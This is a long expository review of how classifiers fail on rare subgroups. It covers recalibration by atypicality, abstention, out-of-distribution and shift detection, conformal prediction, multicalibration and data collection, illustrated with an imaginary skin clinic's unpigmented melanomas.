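Some of the largest gaps that Yuksekgonul and colleagues report come from networks trained on classes of very unequal size. In ImageNet-LT, an artificially skewed version of ImageNet, a few classes have many training images and most have few. A ResNeXt50 network had an accuracy of 72% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.019 on test images from the most common fifth of classes, but an accuracy of 11% and an ECE of 0.324 on those from the rarest fifth.

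These figures make the network's confidence look more misleading than it is. Sorting test images by their true class can make even a perfectly calibrated classifier look overconfident on rare classes. Suppose 100 lesions at the imaginary skin clinic look alike, but 70 are harmless and 30 are melanomas. A classifier that calls each one harmless with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But on the melanomas alone, its confidence would be 70% and its accuracy would be zero.

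The test set had the same number of images from every class, so the class frequencies also changed between training and testing, which is a distribution shift. Melanomas make up 10% of the clinic's lesions, so in a test set with equal classes they would be nine times as common relative to harmless lesions. The classifier's 70% confidence that a lesion with this appearance is harmless is exactly right for the clinic but far too high for the test set, where 79% of such lesions would be melanomas.

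The same shift can explain much of the improvement. The calibration images were also evenly divided among the classes, and the rarest classes received the largest corrections, as one would expect from a change in class frequencies alone. On ImageNet-LT, atypicality-aware recalibration raised accuracy on the rarest fifth of classes from 11% to 32% and lowered it on the most common fifth from 72% to 63%. The average over the five groups rose from 44% to 50%. On data with classes as unequal as in training, the same corrections would probably lower overall accuracy.

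### Skin tones

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested whether atypicality-aware recalibration could help groups of patients without data on who belonged to each group. They used Fitzpatrick17k, which has 16,577 photographs of skin conditions in nine classes, most labelled with the patient's skin tone. They compared the method with a single temperature for all photographs and with a separate temperature for each skin-tone group.

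They report that atypicality-aware recalibration improved accuracy and ECE for every group. Its accuracy on the worst group was 69%, with an ECE of 0.072, compared with 63% and 0.062 on the best group for the other two methods. They describe the 69% as "close to" the 63%, although it would be clearly better, so one of the accuracies may be a mistake.

Even if the figures are right, atypicality may not explain the gain in accuracy. Inflammatory conditions make up 10,886 of the photographs, so a program that always answered "inflammatory" would be right 66% of the time, more often than the original network in its best group. The class corrections can move doubtful cases into this large class, which alone could raise accuracy by several points. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on dangerous conditions here, since only 3.5% of the photographs show malignant melanomas.

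Fitting a separate temperature for each skin tone gave almost the same results as fitting one temperature for everyone. The groups may have needed similar temperatures, which would fit the earlier point that an image from a rare group of patients need not be atypical. This is more likely than the explanation Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest, that some groups had too few calibration images, because each group needed only one temperature and the darkest-skinned group had 555 images to fit it.

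### Atypicality as a language model rates it

A study of medical questions seems to contradict the link between atypicality and calibration. In *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024) asked four commercial language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, questions from three medical datasets. Each model gave an answer, its confidence, and a score for how typical the scenario was, from 0 (highly atypical) to 1 (typical). In a second version, the model scored each symptom separately.

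When Qin and colleagues grouped GPT-3.5's answers by these scores, the ECE went up and down without any clear pattern. Accuracy was higher for typical cases in some tests but not in others. Yet the scores seemed useful for correcting the confidence:

new confidence = confidence × e^(A − 1)

A score of 1 leaves the confidence unchanged, and a score of 0.5 lowers a confidence of 90% to 55%. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the ECE was lower with the scenario scores than with a plain request for confidence. For GPT-3.5 on MedQA, a set of questions based on US medical licensing exams, the ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.084.

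These two findings are compatible because the formula can only lower confidence, and the models were overconfident. GPT-3.5 answered 53% of the MedQA questions correctly, and its ECE implies an average confidence of about 88% if it was overconfident throughout. Multiplying every confidence by 0.6 would bring the average down to 53% without using any information about which cases are atypical. Qin and colleagues did not include such a fixed reduction in their comparison.

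AUROC helps to separate the two explanations. Here, it is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. A fixed reduction in confidence would leave it unchanged, while useful information about individual questions should raise it. AUROC fell in nine of the 12 combinations with the scenario scores and rose in eight of 12 with the symptom scores, which generally reduced the ECE less. The prompts also differed, so part of these changes may come from different answers and confidences, but the large drop in ECE looks mostly like a general reduction in confidence.

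Qin and colleagues do not refute the findings on image classifiers either, because they asked a model to rate how atypical a medical case was, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues calculated atypicality from the training data or from the probability that a language model gives to a text. A model's rating may reflect how doctors see the case rather than how well the training data represent it. For example, a rare disease can appear often in exam questions. The disagreement is therefore a reason not to measure atypicality simply by asking a model.

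### Changing the training instead

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) tries to prevent overconfidence during training, whereas recalibration starts from a trained network. It treats the class scores as a vector. The vector's direction determines which class the network predicts, and increasing its length raises the confidence without changing the prediction. Ordinary training can keep reducing the loss by lengthening the vector even when the prediction is already correct.

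The method first gives each training example a typicalness τ between 0 and 1. (This τ has nothing to do with temperature.) It calculates the mean and variance of the numbers in the example's embedding and compares them with those of 20,000 examples that the network recently classified correctly. The loss for the example is then

loss = τ × (cross-entropy with the arrow's length fixed at T) + (1 − τ) × (ordinary cross-entropy)

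T = 10 + 90 × (1 − τ)

When T is large, training does less to improve the direction of an atypical example's vector of class scores. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one leads by 0.1 when the vector has length 1. The fixed-length loss is 0.31 at T = 10 but only 0.00005 at T = 100, so at T = 100 training hardly moves the direction any further towards the label. In use, the network's confidence depends only on this direction.

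Typicalness-aware learning produced small gains on ordinary test images. AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.871 for ResNet50 on ImageNet, and by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points for three convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. FMFP, a 2022 training method that does not use typicalness, did better on all three networks, and adding typicalness-aware learning to it lowered the AUROC each time. The combination was best only when the test also included out-of-distribution images, from classes the network had never learned.

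The method also has a slightly different aim, which is for confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper does not report calibration for rare subgroups. It also counts ambiguous pictures as atypical, such as a figure with a horse's head and a human body. Lower confidence is appropriate for such a picture because its label is doubtful, but an unpigmented melanoma has a definite label that the network should learn.

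### Equally atypical but not equally reliable

Recalibration by atypicality treats two inputs alike if they have the same atypicality and the same class probabilities. This is a mistake if the inputs come from two rare subgroups and the network is accurate on only one of them. Suppose inputs from both subgroups get a confidence of 70%, but the network is right on 90% of the first subgroup and 50% of the second. If the subgroups are equally common, the average accuracy is also 70%, so the method would leave the confidence unchanged for both.

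*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* includes an artificial dataset whose inputs are spread evenly over a square, so none is more atypical than another. The classifier's miscalibration still rises and falls in waves across the square, and a density score could not show where it is high. The paper instead estimates the miscalibration at each point from the labels of examples that are nearby in a representation learned for this purpose.

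Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, criticise earlier methods for considering how dense the data are around an input but not where the input lies. They train a small additional network that produces new class probabilities, and penalise it when these differ from the class proportions among similar examples. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of microscope images of tissue, the average gap between the network's probabilities and the labels of nearby examples was smaller than for any other method tested.

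The worst gap for any single input is more relevant to rare subgroups, and the results on this measure were mixed. The method was clearly best on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 its worst gap was 0.702, almost the same as a much simpler method's 0.703, and on the tissue images an existing method did better, with 0.691 against 0.729. Barbera and colleagues attribute the small advantage on CIFAR-100 to the dataset having at most 600 images per class. They also tested only ResNets, a design from 2015, so it is unclear how well the method works on transformers.

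The shortage of examples is much worse for a rare subgroup. The skin clinic has only about five unpigmented melanomas per 1,000 photographs, so an estimate based on them alone would be very uncertain. Including similar-looking lesions would make the estimate mostly reflect pink spots.

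## Abstention, alarms for unfamiliar inputs, and prediction sets

Developers often have too few examples of a rare subgroup to correct the classifier's confidence on it, but they can try to limit the harm from its mistakes. The classifier can abstain when its confidence is low, a separate program can flag inputs that look unfamiliar, or the classifier can output several possible labels instead of one. Each of these methods can work well on average and still fail on a rare subgroup, such as patients with unpigmented melanomas.

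### Declining to answer

A classifier that may abstain gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.8 and a diagnostic classifier's confidence is 0.7, a doctor makes the diagnosis instead. Raising the threshold lowers the share of inputs the classifier answers (the answer rate) and usually raises its accuracy on those inputs.

Abstention should help weak subgroups most, because they have more errors to remove. Suppose a threshold removes half of the errors and a tenth of the correct predictions in every subgroup. Accuracy would then rise from 93% to 96% on a strong subgroup and from 31% to 45% on a weak one.

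Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found much less benefit in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), which they summarise on the blog of the Stanford AI Lab. They tested five datasets in which classifiers tend to rely on shortcut features. As the answer rate fell, average accuracy rose on all five, but accuracy on the worst group often did not:

| Dataset | Task | Worst-group accuracy as the answer rate fell |
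|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in portraits | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Rose by at most 10 points, and sometimes fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs | Rose by at most 10 points, and sometimes fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Rose by at most 10 points, and sometimes fell |
| MNLI | Relation between two sentences | Rose slowly, but stayed below 80% until the answer rate was very low |

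The 10-point limit leaves out the lowest answer rates, where few predictions remain and the results are noisy.

In the chest X-ray task, the shortcut feature is again a chest drain, which doctors also use to treat fluid around the lungs. Abstention barely improved accuracy on patients who had fluid but no drain, the ones who still needed treatment. The researchers selected X-rays so that drains and fluid appeared together even more often than in the original collection, so the problem would probably be less severe in an ordinary hospital.

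### When abstaining makes a group worse

Whether abstention helps a group depends on how confident the classifier is when it is right and when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues combine the two in a number called the margin:

margin = confidence if the prediction is correct, −confidence if it is wrong

For two classes, it helps to measure confidence on a scale where zero means that the classifier has no preference. With a threshold t, the classifier abstains whenever the margin lies between −t and t, so

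accuracy on answered inputs = P(margin ≥ t) / [P(margin ≥ t) + P(margin ≤ −t)]

A higher threshold removes both correct and wrong predictions. Accuracy rises only if it removes a larger proportion of the wrong ones. Take three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1:

| Average margin | Accuracy if it always answers | Accuracy at t = 1 | Answer rate at t = 1 |
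|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 38% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

Most predictions in the last group are wrong, and the wrong ones tend to be more confident than the correct ones. If this group makes up 1% of inputs and the first group makes up the other 99%, overall accuracy rises from 92.7% to 98.7%, while accuracy on the rare group falls from 31% to 18%.

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of margin distributions, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more and falls steadily if it starts lower. These distributions are "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative probability curves downwards on the left side. The tail of confident errors therefore thins out at a constant or increasing rate further to the left.

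Without this condition, abstention can lower accuracy on a group even if the classifier is right on most of the group. Suppose that for 100 lesions of a rare kind, the classifier is right on 60 with 70% confidence and wrong on 40 with 90% confidence. If it abstains below 80% confidence, it answers only on the 40 and gets all of them wrong. Overconfidence on atypical inputs makes such cases more likely.

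Raising the threshold can only remove answers, so the total number of wrong answers cannot rise even when accuracy falls. Out of 100 inputs from the weakest group in the table, the classifier gets 69 wrong if it always answers and 31 wrong at t = 1. The group is better off if a competent doctor handles the inputs the classifier declines, but a patient who does get an answer from the classifier has less reason to trust it.

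Changing how confidence is calculated did not solve the problem. Jones and colleagues measured confidence with the softmax probability and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and checks how much its answers vary. Both methods were especially overconfident on wrong predictions from the worst-performing groups.

If a classifier were calibrated within each group, so that 90% confidence meant 90% accuracy in every group, abstaining below 90% confidence would ensure that it is right on at least 90% of the inputs it answers in each group. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proves that abstention improves performance on every group under a related condition called sufficiency, which roughly requires that the group add no information about the label beyond what the classifier's output provides.

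### Who gets no answer

Abstention can leave some groups with far fewer answers even when accuracy is good in every group. In the invented example, the classifier answers 70% of inputs from the strongest group and 38% of inputs from the others. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), which studies abstention in models that connect images with text, measures this disparity as the gap between the overall answer rate and the rate for the least answered group. A developer who reports only the overall answer rate would miss this gap.

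According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), a classifier with a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups. The paper proposes making predictions for a small subgroup that are consistent with the broader subgroups it belongs to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every fair prediction. This would give small subgroups more predictions, but not necessarily better ones. For example, the broader subgroup for an unpigmented melanoma could be the clinic's unpigmented lesions. About 95% of these are harmless, so a prediction consistent with that subgroup could miss the melanoma.

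The harm from abstention depends on what happens to the person after the model abstains. The dermatologists in the ADAE test caught more of the unpigmented melanomas than the network did, so referring these patients to them would have helped. Where no specialist is available, the patient may get no diagnosis. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people they would rather not serve.

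### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

A classifier may be confident about an input that is unlike anything in its training data, so many developers add an out-of-distribution detector. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) describes the task as separating inputs close to the training distribution from those farther away. Some detectors use the input's distance from training examples in the embedding, much like an atypicality score. Others, such as the widely used ODIN, start from the classifier's confidence. ODIN changes the image very slightly to raise the confidence, divides the class scores by a temperature, and treats the input as unfamiliar if the resulting confidence is low.

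The best signal for detecting an unfamiliar input depends on how much the input differs from the training data. Zöngür and colleagues split a network's embedding into a part that strongly affects the predicted class and a part that hardly affects it. The part with little effect was better at detecting inputs very different from the training data. For smaller differences, one group of existing methods worked better using only the part with a strong effect. A rare subgroup would often resemble the harder case of small differences. An unpigmented melanoma, for example, is still a skin lesion photographed in the usual way.

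Rare subgroups make the alarm's threshold hard to set. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the imaginary skin clinic's unpigmented melanomas and 5% of its other lesions. Out of 10,000 lesions, it flags 40 of the 50 unpigmented melanomas and about 500 others. If the clinic rejects flagged photographs, four in five patients with unpigmented melanomas get no help from a system meant to find melanomas. If it loosens the threshold to accept their photographs, the classifier will label many of their melanomas harmless.

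The detector's score does not distinguish an unusual melanoma from an image that does not belong, such as a chest X-ray. The clinic could send all flagged images to a doctor instead of rejecting them. In this example, the doctor would review about 13 images for each unpigmented melanoma among them, which seems worthwhile. But 80% is a generous assumption, and if the network represents these melanomas as ordinary pink spots, the detector will flag hardly any.

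Detectors can also learn to reject rare inputs, because some developers train them on artificial out-of-distribution examples that may fall in a sparse part of the real distribution. In *phepy*, Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2025) built a test for a similar difficulty, in which a detector must recognise a thin region of valid inputs inside a much larger space. They recommend adjusting the weight of artificial examples during training, since conflicts between real and artificial examples blur the boundary.

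### Detecting a change in the mix of patients

An alarm that examines one input at a time can completely miss a subpopulation shift, such as a rise in the share of patients from a subgroup on which the classifier performs poorly. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They trained one network on every digit except 5 and another on all ten digits, then tested the detector ODIN with each network on only 5s. For each network, they set ODIN's threshold to accept 95% of images from that network's training distribution.

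| Training digits | 5s flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All except 5 | 80% | 0.96 |
| All ten | 4% | 0.44 |

ODIN correctly did not flag individual 5s after the network had learned them. A single 5 is normal, but a thousand in a row would show that the mix of digits has changed. However, 5s make up about a tenth of the training digits, so the experiment doesn't show how detectors treat a rare kind of input.

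Koch and colleagues propose comparing whole samples instead, one from the data used to validate the classifier and one from the data in use. The comparison is a statistical test of whether both samples come from the same distribution. One version relies on a similarity score between pairs of images:

difference = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

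If both samples come from the same distribution, the expected difference is zero. To judge whether a measured difference could be due to chance, the tester pools the images, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split produces a difference at least as large. Koch and colleagues used a neural network to calculate the similarity, and trained it to make real differences between samples easier to detect. They also tried a simpler test that compares how the classifier's probabilities for each class are distributed in the two samples.

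They made 5s up to 100 times as common relative to the other digits. They did the same with lymph node tissue images from one hospital, on which a tumour classifier did worse. They report that the test with learned similarities reliably detected these changes.

Samples are more informative than single inputs because small departures add up. Among 200 lesions, the specialist hospital would see ten unpigmented melanomas on average, and the imaginary clinic would see one. The chance of seeing ten or more at the clinic's rate is about one in ten million. A real test would be less sensitive because it compares images without knowing which ones show unpigmented melanomas.

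However, these tests detect only changes. If unpigmented melanomas made up 0.5% of the validation data and make up 0.5% of the patients now, there is no change for a population test to detect, even if the classifier has missed every one of them from the start. An alarm about the mix of patients also doesn't identify which patient needs a second look.

Later methods add information about errors to the comparison. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing the inputs together with a record of whether each prediction was correct. Such a test can detect a drop in performance in one local group even if average performance has not changed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes SHIFT, which first tests whether performance has dropped seriously in any sufficiently large subgroup and then looks for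 the variables that explain the drop. Both methods need correct labels for inputs seen during deployment, and SHIFT's minimum subgroup size again excludes the rarest subgroups.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction gives a prediction set, a list of candidate labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The procedure for a classifier is short. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, describe it with this basic score for skin and mouth lesions:

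1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true class.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a coverage of 1 − α, use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new input, include every class whose score, 1 minus its probability, is at most q.

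With 999 calibration examples and a target of 95%, q is the 950th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 15%. A lesion with a 96% probability of being harmless gets the set {harmless}, while one with an 82% probability gets {harmless, melanoma}.

The guarantee holds if the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Its score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 combined scores, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. A poor classifier has the same guarantee as a good one, but needs larger sets to meet it.

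A set with two labels still leaves the doctor to choose between them. Ghosh and colleagues tried to automate that choice on mouth photographs with three classes: benign, potentially malignant and cancer. If the classifier predicts "potentially malignant" but the set contains other labels, their rule picks the most probable of those. Accuracy on cancers, the rarest class, rose from 64.3% to 82.1%, while accuracy on potentially malignant lesions fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. The cancer percentages are consistent with 28 cancers in the test set, which would make the improvement five cases. The improvement also comes from the rule for choosing a label, which the conformal guarantee does not cover.

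### Full coverage for most and none for a few

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it can fail for a small group in the same way that overall accuracy can. If every prediction set for 95% of patients contains the right label, and no set for the other 5% does, then

overall coverage = 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but never for those under 25. A patient would presumably prefer a guarantee that applies to people like them.

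The strongest such guarantee would be 95% coverage for every possible input. Earlier work, which Barber and colleagues summarise, proves that no useful method can achieve this without assumptions about the distribution. For numerical predictions, such as the change in a patient's blood pressure, the predicted range would have to be infinitely wide on average at almost every input that does not recur exactly. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives this impossibility differently.

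Suppose a photograph of a skin lesion is unlike any in the training or calibration data. Those data could be the same whether lesions that look exactly like it are melanomas or harmless. A method that guarantees 95% coverage for this photograph in both cases must include each label at least 95% of the time. It would therefore nearly always give both labels, which would not help the doctor decide between them.

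A weaker aim is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A simple way to achieve this is to keep the overall miss rate at or below αδ, where α is the miss rate allowed in each group, here 5%. This works because, as with error rates, a group's miss rate cannot exceed the overall miss rate divided by the group's share. For groups that make up at least 1% of the population, the limit is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, which means overall coverage of at least 99.95%.

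| Smallest group protected | Overall coverage needed | Fewest calibration examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 199 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 1,999 |
| 0.5% | 99.975% | 3,999 |

If there are fewer calibration examples than the table gives, position (n + 1)(1 − αδ) is past the end of the list of scores, and the prediction set must contain every class. If there are exactly that many, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so a single mislabelled photograph can make nearly every prediction set include both labels.

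Barber and colleagues prove that no method can give essentially narrower numerical ranges than this crude one when the guarantee must hold for every group above the size limit, including groups whose members have nothing in common. People rarely need such a strong guarantee. A patient, for example, wants the prediction to be reliable for similar patients. When the guarantee covers only a limited family of groups, such as patients within some distance of a given one, better methods exist. How much wider the ranges must be then depends on how complicated the family is.

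### Separate thresholds for known groups

If people can name a group, the simplest solution is to calculate a separate threshold from that group's calibration examples. A 95% coverage target requires at least 19 examples from the group. The method also depends on choosing the right group, which is easy to get wrong.

At the imaginary clinic, melanomas make up 4.8% of unpigmented lesions, so prediction sets could miss every one of them and still meet a guarantee of 95% coverage for unpigmented lesions. The sets could also miss them all under a 95% guarantee for melanomas, because exactly 5% of the clinic's melanomas are unpigmented. To protect these patients, the clinic needs a separate threshold for including "melanoma" when a lesion has no pigment. Setting this threshold with an expected 19 unpigmented melanomas would require about 3,800 randomly chosen lesions.

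Ensuring coverage for rare groups also tends to make predictions for them less precise. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tests predictions of how Alzheimer's disease will progress. One version of the standard method fell short of the coverage target in 44% of high-risk subgroups. A method that adjusts its ranges for each listed subgroup corrected this, but on rare clinical subgroups with many extreme values, its ranges were 1.68 times as wide as those from a single overall threshold. The paper's own method achieved the same coverage with ranges up to about 35% narrower in clinical subgroups, while the two methods performed alike on large demographic groups.

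### Grouping inputs without names

When nobody has labelled the subgroups, inputs can be grouped by atypicality instead. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built 95% prediction sets for ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a ResNet50 and two existing methods. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) ranks the classes from most to least probable and uses the running total of their probabilities as the score. Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) adds a penalty that keeps unlikely classes out of the set. Both methods met the 95% coverage target overall but missed it on highly atypical inputs and on inputs where the model had low confidence.

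Their alternative sorts the calibration images into a grid by confidence and atypicality and calculates a separate threshold for each cell. This improved coverage in the cells where it had been too low, with opposite effects on the average size of the sets:

| Method | One threshold for all | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| APS | 21.3 labels | 15.6 labels |
| RAPS | 4.2 labels | 9.1 labels |

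Using separate thresholds with APS improves coverage of weak cells and makes the prediction sets smaller. With RAPS, separate thresholds more than double the average set size, but the original, smaller sets too often left out the correct label for difficult images. Compared with the original RAPS sets, the new ones were smaller for confident predictions and larger for uncertain ones, as a user would want.

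Coverage in each cell is still an average, so the prediction sets can cover one rare subgroup well and another in the same cell badly. For example, if the network confidently misclassifies an unpigmented melanoma as a pink spot, the image falls in the same cell as typical, easy images and gets a small set that probably leaves out "melanoma".

Stochastic grouping conformal prediction instead learns which inputs should share calibration information. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, start from the observation that the same score can be normal for a difficult input and extreme for an easy one. They convert each score s into a percentile for inputs like x:

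percentile = w₁(x) F₁(s) + … + w_K(x) F_K(s)

Each F is a curve that turns scores into percentiles, and all inputs share the same K curves. A neural network calculates the weights w from the input. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much each curve counts. The usual conformal procedure then runs on the percentiles instead of the raw scores.

Coverage over the whole population holds however badly the network learns the weights. For a subgroup G, the guarantee is weaker:

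coverage in G ≥ 1 − α − Δ_G

Here Δ_G is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of percentiles in the subgroup and in the whole population. If the learned percentiles were perfect, Δ_G would be zero for every subgroup, including ones nobody had thought of. But nobody can measure Δ_G for an unlabelled rare subgroup, so the formula does not give a usable minimum for it.

With a target of 90%, Zhong and colleagues measured how far coverage in each subgroup was from the target, in either direction, and averaged the gaps:

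| Data | Gap, one threshold | Gap, stochastic grouping | Labels per set, one threshold | Labels per set, stochastic grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial heart patients | 14.5 points | 4.2 points | 2.31 | 2.23 |
| Nursery school applications | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 2.17 | 1.09 |
| Hospital records | 27.1 points | 0.8 points | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| Breast tissue images | 15.7 points | 6.2 points | 2.89 | 2.22 |

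Stochastic grouping shrank the gaps on all four datasets without producing larger prediction sets. The nursery data are the most relevant, because the researchers made one subgroup scarce by removing 90% of it and also added wrong labels. Stochastic grouping left its largest gap on these data, and a much older approach that protects one recorded attribute at a time did almost as well, with a gap of 12.1 points. Stochastic grouping seems to help most when subgroups differ in difficulty but have enough examples to learn from.

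### Multicalibration

Multicalibration aims to correct the probabilities themselves, for many overlapping groups at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start with a class of functions, such as all combinations of four recorded attributes or all small decision trees. Each function answers yes or no for every person and so defines a group. A predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every group S in the class and nearly every predicted probability v,

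|v − average true probability among members of S with prediction v| ≤ α

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) uses a hospital risk score as its example. Multicalibration requires that, among patients with a score of 0.3, about 30% of those over 60 have the bad outcome, as do about 30% of women and about 30% of every other listed group. Recalibrating each group separately does not work, because a woman over 60 belongs to two groups and might get two different corrections.

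The algorithm makes one correction at a time:

1. Start with any predictor, such as a trained network.
2. Search for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than the tolerance.
3. Shift the predictions for those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

A later correction can undo part of an earlier one, but the process still ends. Suppose 2% of patients belong to some group and have a predicted risk of 10%, but their true average risk is 40%. Raising their predictions by 30 percentage points lowers the average squared error over all patients by 0.02 × 0.3², or 0.0018. Every correction lowers this error by at least some minimum amount, and the error can't go below zero. This is also why multicalibration barely reduces accuracy.

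Because the algorithm chooses each correction based on the data, it could correct differences that are due to chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with differential privacy. The noise that hindered learning from rare examples in private training helps here by keeping the corrections from depending too much on individual examples.

The guarantee takes a lot of data. Their better bound on the number of labelled examples grows as

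log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is again the smallest share of the population that a group may have. Halving γ multiplies the bound by 2.8, a great improvement on the 64 of their simplest bound, but halving the tolerance α still multiplies it by 45. With a tolerance of 0.05 and groups as small as 0.5%, the formula gives about 40 billion even before the logarithm and any constant factors. This is an upper bound for the worst case, and a real dataset may need far fewer examples, but the theory offers no assurance at the size of most medical datasets.

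*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) has since determined how the amount of data needed for multicalibration depends on the error ε, measured by a form of ECE, when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks. Apart from slowly growing factors, the amount is proportional to 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of four. For a fixed number of groups, the amount remains proportional to 1/ε².

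The basic multicalibration algorithm can also be too slow, because it checks every group in turn and a class such as all small decision trees contains too many. A learning algorithm that can find weak patterns in noisy labels can speed up the search. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is, in general, as hard as finding such patterns, and no fast general method for doing that is known.

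A predictor can also be multicalibrated and still miss every member of a rare subgroup. If the functions cannot tell unpigmented melanomas from pink spots, a predictor that gives every unpigmented lesion a 4.8% risk of melanoma is multicalibrated. As with the blurred photographs, "harmless" is then always the more probable class, so the predictor misses every unpigmented melanoma. The probability is still useful, because a doctor who sees a risk of almost 5% instead of 0.1% may well order a biopsy.

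## Whether more data, reweighting or larger models remove the failures

Abstention and prediction sets limit the harm from a classifier's mistakes on a rare subgroup without changing the classifier. To remove the mistakes, developers can collect more examples of the subgroup, give the existing examples more weight in training, or start from a network already trained on a much larger dataset.

How well each remedy works is also evidence about the cause. If the network has seen too few examples of a rare subgroup, adding more should help a great deal, while reweighting the existing ones should help less because it adds no information. But if the network has learned the right features and still relies on a shortcut, reweighting may be enough.

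### Which examples to collect

The learning curves of Chen and colleagues suggest that a new example helps most when it comes from the smallest group. Suppose one group is 1,000 times as common as another, both in training and in deployment, and the reducible error in each group is proportional to n^(−0.35), where n is the number of training examples from that group. An extra example from the rare group would lower even the overall error about 11 times as much as an extra example from the common group. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the groups are equally hard and that examples from one don't improve predictions on the other.

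Developers often aim for equal numbers from every group, which can be expensive or impossible. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, asked whether balance is necessary. In their mathematical model, a classifier separates two classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds, using one feature that reflects the label and another, such as the background, that may be a shortcut. For the four combinations of bird and background,

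accuracy on a group = Φ((m₁ ± τm₂ ± b) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly the bird and the background show up in the features, τ is the relative weight the classifier gives to the background, and b is its overall bias towards one class. The first sign is plus if the background agrees with the label and minus otherwise. The second sign depends on the class.

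With m₁ = m₂ = 2 and four equal groups, the best classifier ignores the background (τ = 0), and its accuracy is 92.1% in every group. The result is the same if 90% of each kind of bird appears against water, provided the two kinds are equally common, because in both cases the background carries no information about the label.

Pan and colleagues calculated the average accuracy over the four groups for more than 100,000 mixes. A tenth of the mixes reached at least 91.8%, almost as high as a balanced mix. However, this average can hide lower accuracy in some groups. A classifier with τ = 0.1 and b = 0 also averages 91.8%, but it is only 89.7% accurate where the background disagrees with the label.

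Their formula also shows which change in the mix would raise the average fastest, and this is sometimes not a move towards balance. They tested this with real networks on three image datasets and one set of online comments. From three unbalanced starting mixes, following the formula improved accuracy faster than moving towards balance by adding or removing the same number of examples. However, they chose those mixes because the theory predicted a large difference.

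The theory also assumes the best possible classifier for each mix, as if the training data were unlimited. It therefore accounts for the harm from shortcuts but not from having few examples. A group with a 5% share is no problem in the theory, but it could be a serious one in a training set of 200 images, where the group has only 10.

When real examples are hard to find, a language model can write some. In *AIA²*, Rao, Han and Huang (2026) cluster texts by their content and the classifier's predictions, then look for clusters in which some label is scarcer than in the whole dataset. Among texts with that label, a language model rewrites those the classifier handles worst. On three classification datasets, worst-group accuracy was 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points higher than with rewriting random texts, but only 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than with the best competing method. The final worst-group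 accuracies ranged from 58% to 81%. Rewriting keeps the meaning that determines the label, so it varies the wording but probably adds few new kinds of case.

### Where more examples do not help

Random labelling errors slow learning, but their effect fades as the number of examples grows, while that of systematic errors persists. If the labels mostly miss the faint cases, as they may for the joint disease in the X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, a network trained on a larger collection from the same source would learn that mistake more firmly. More photographs also would not show how fast a lesion has grown, so the clinic would have to start recording the growth rate.

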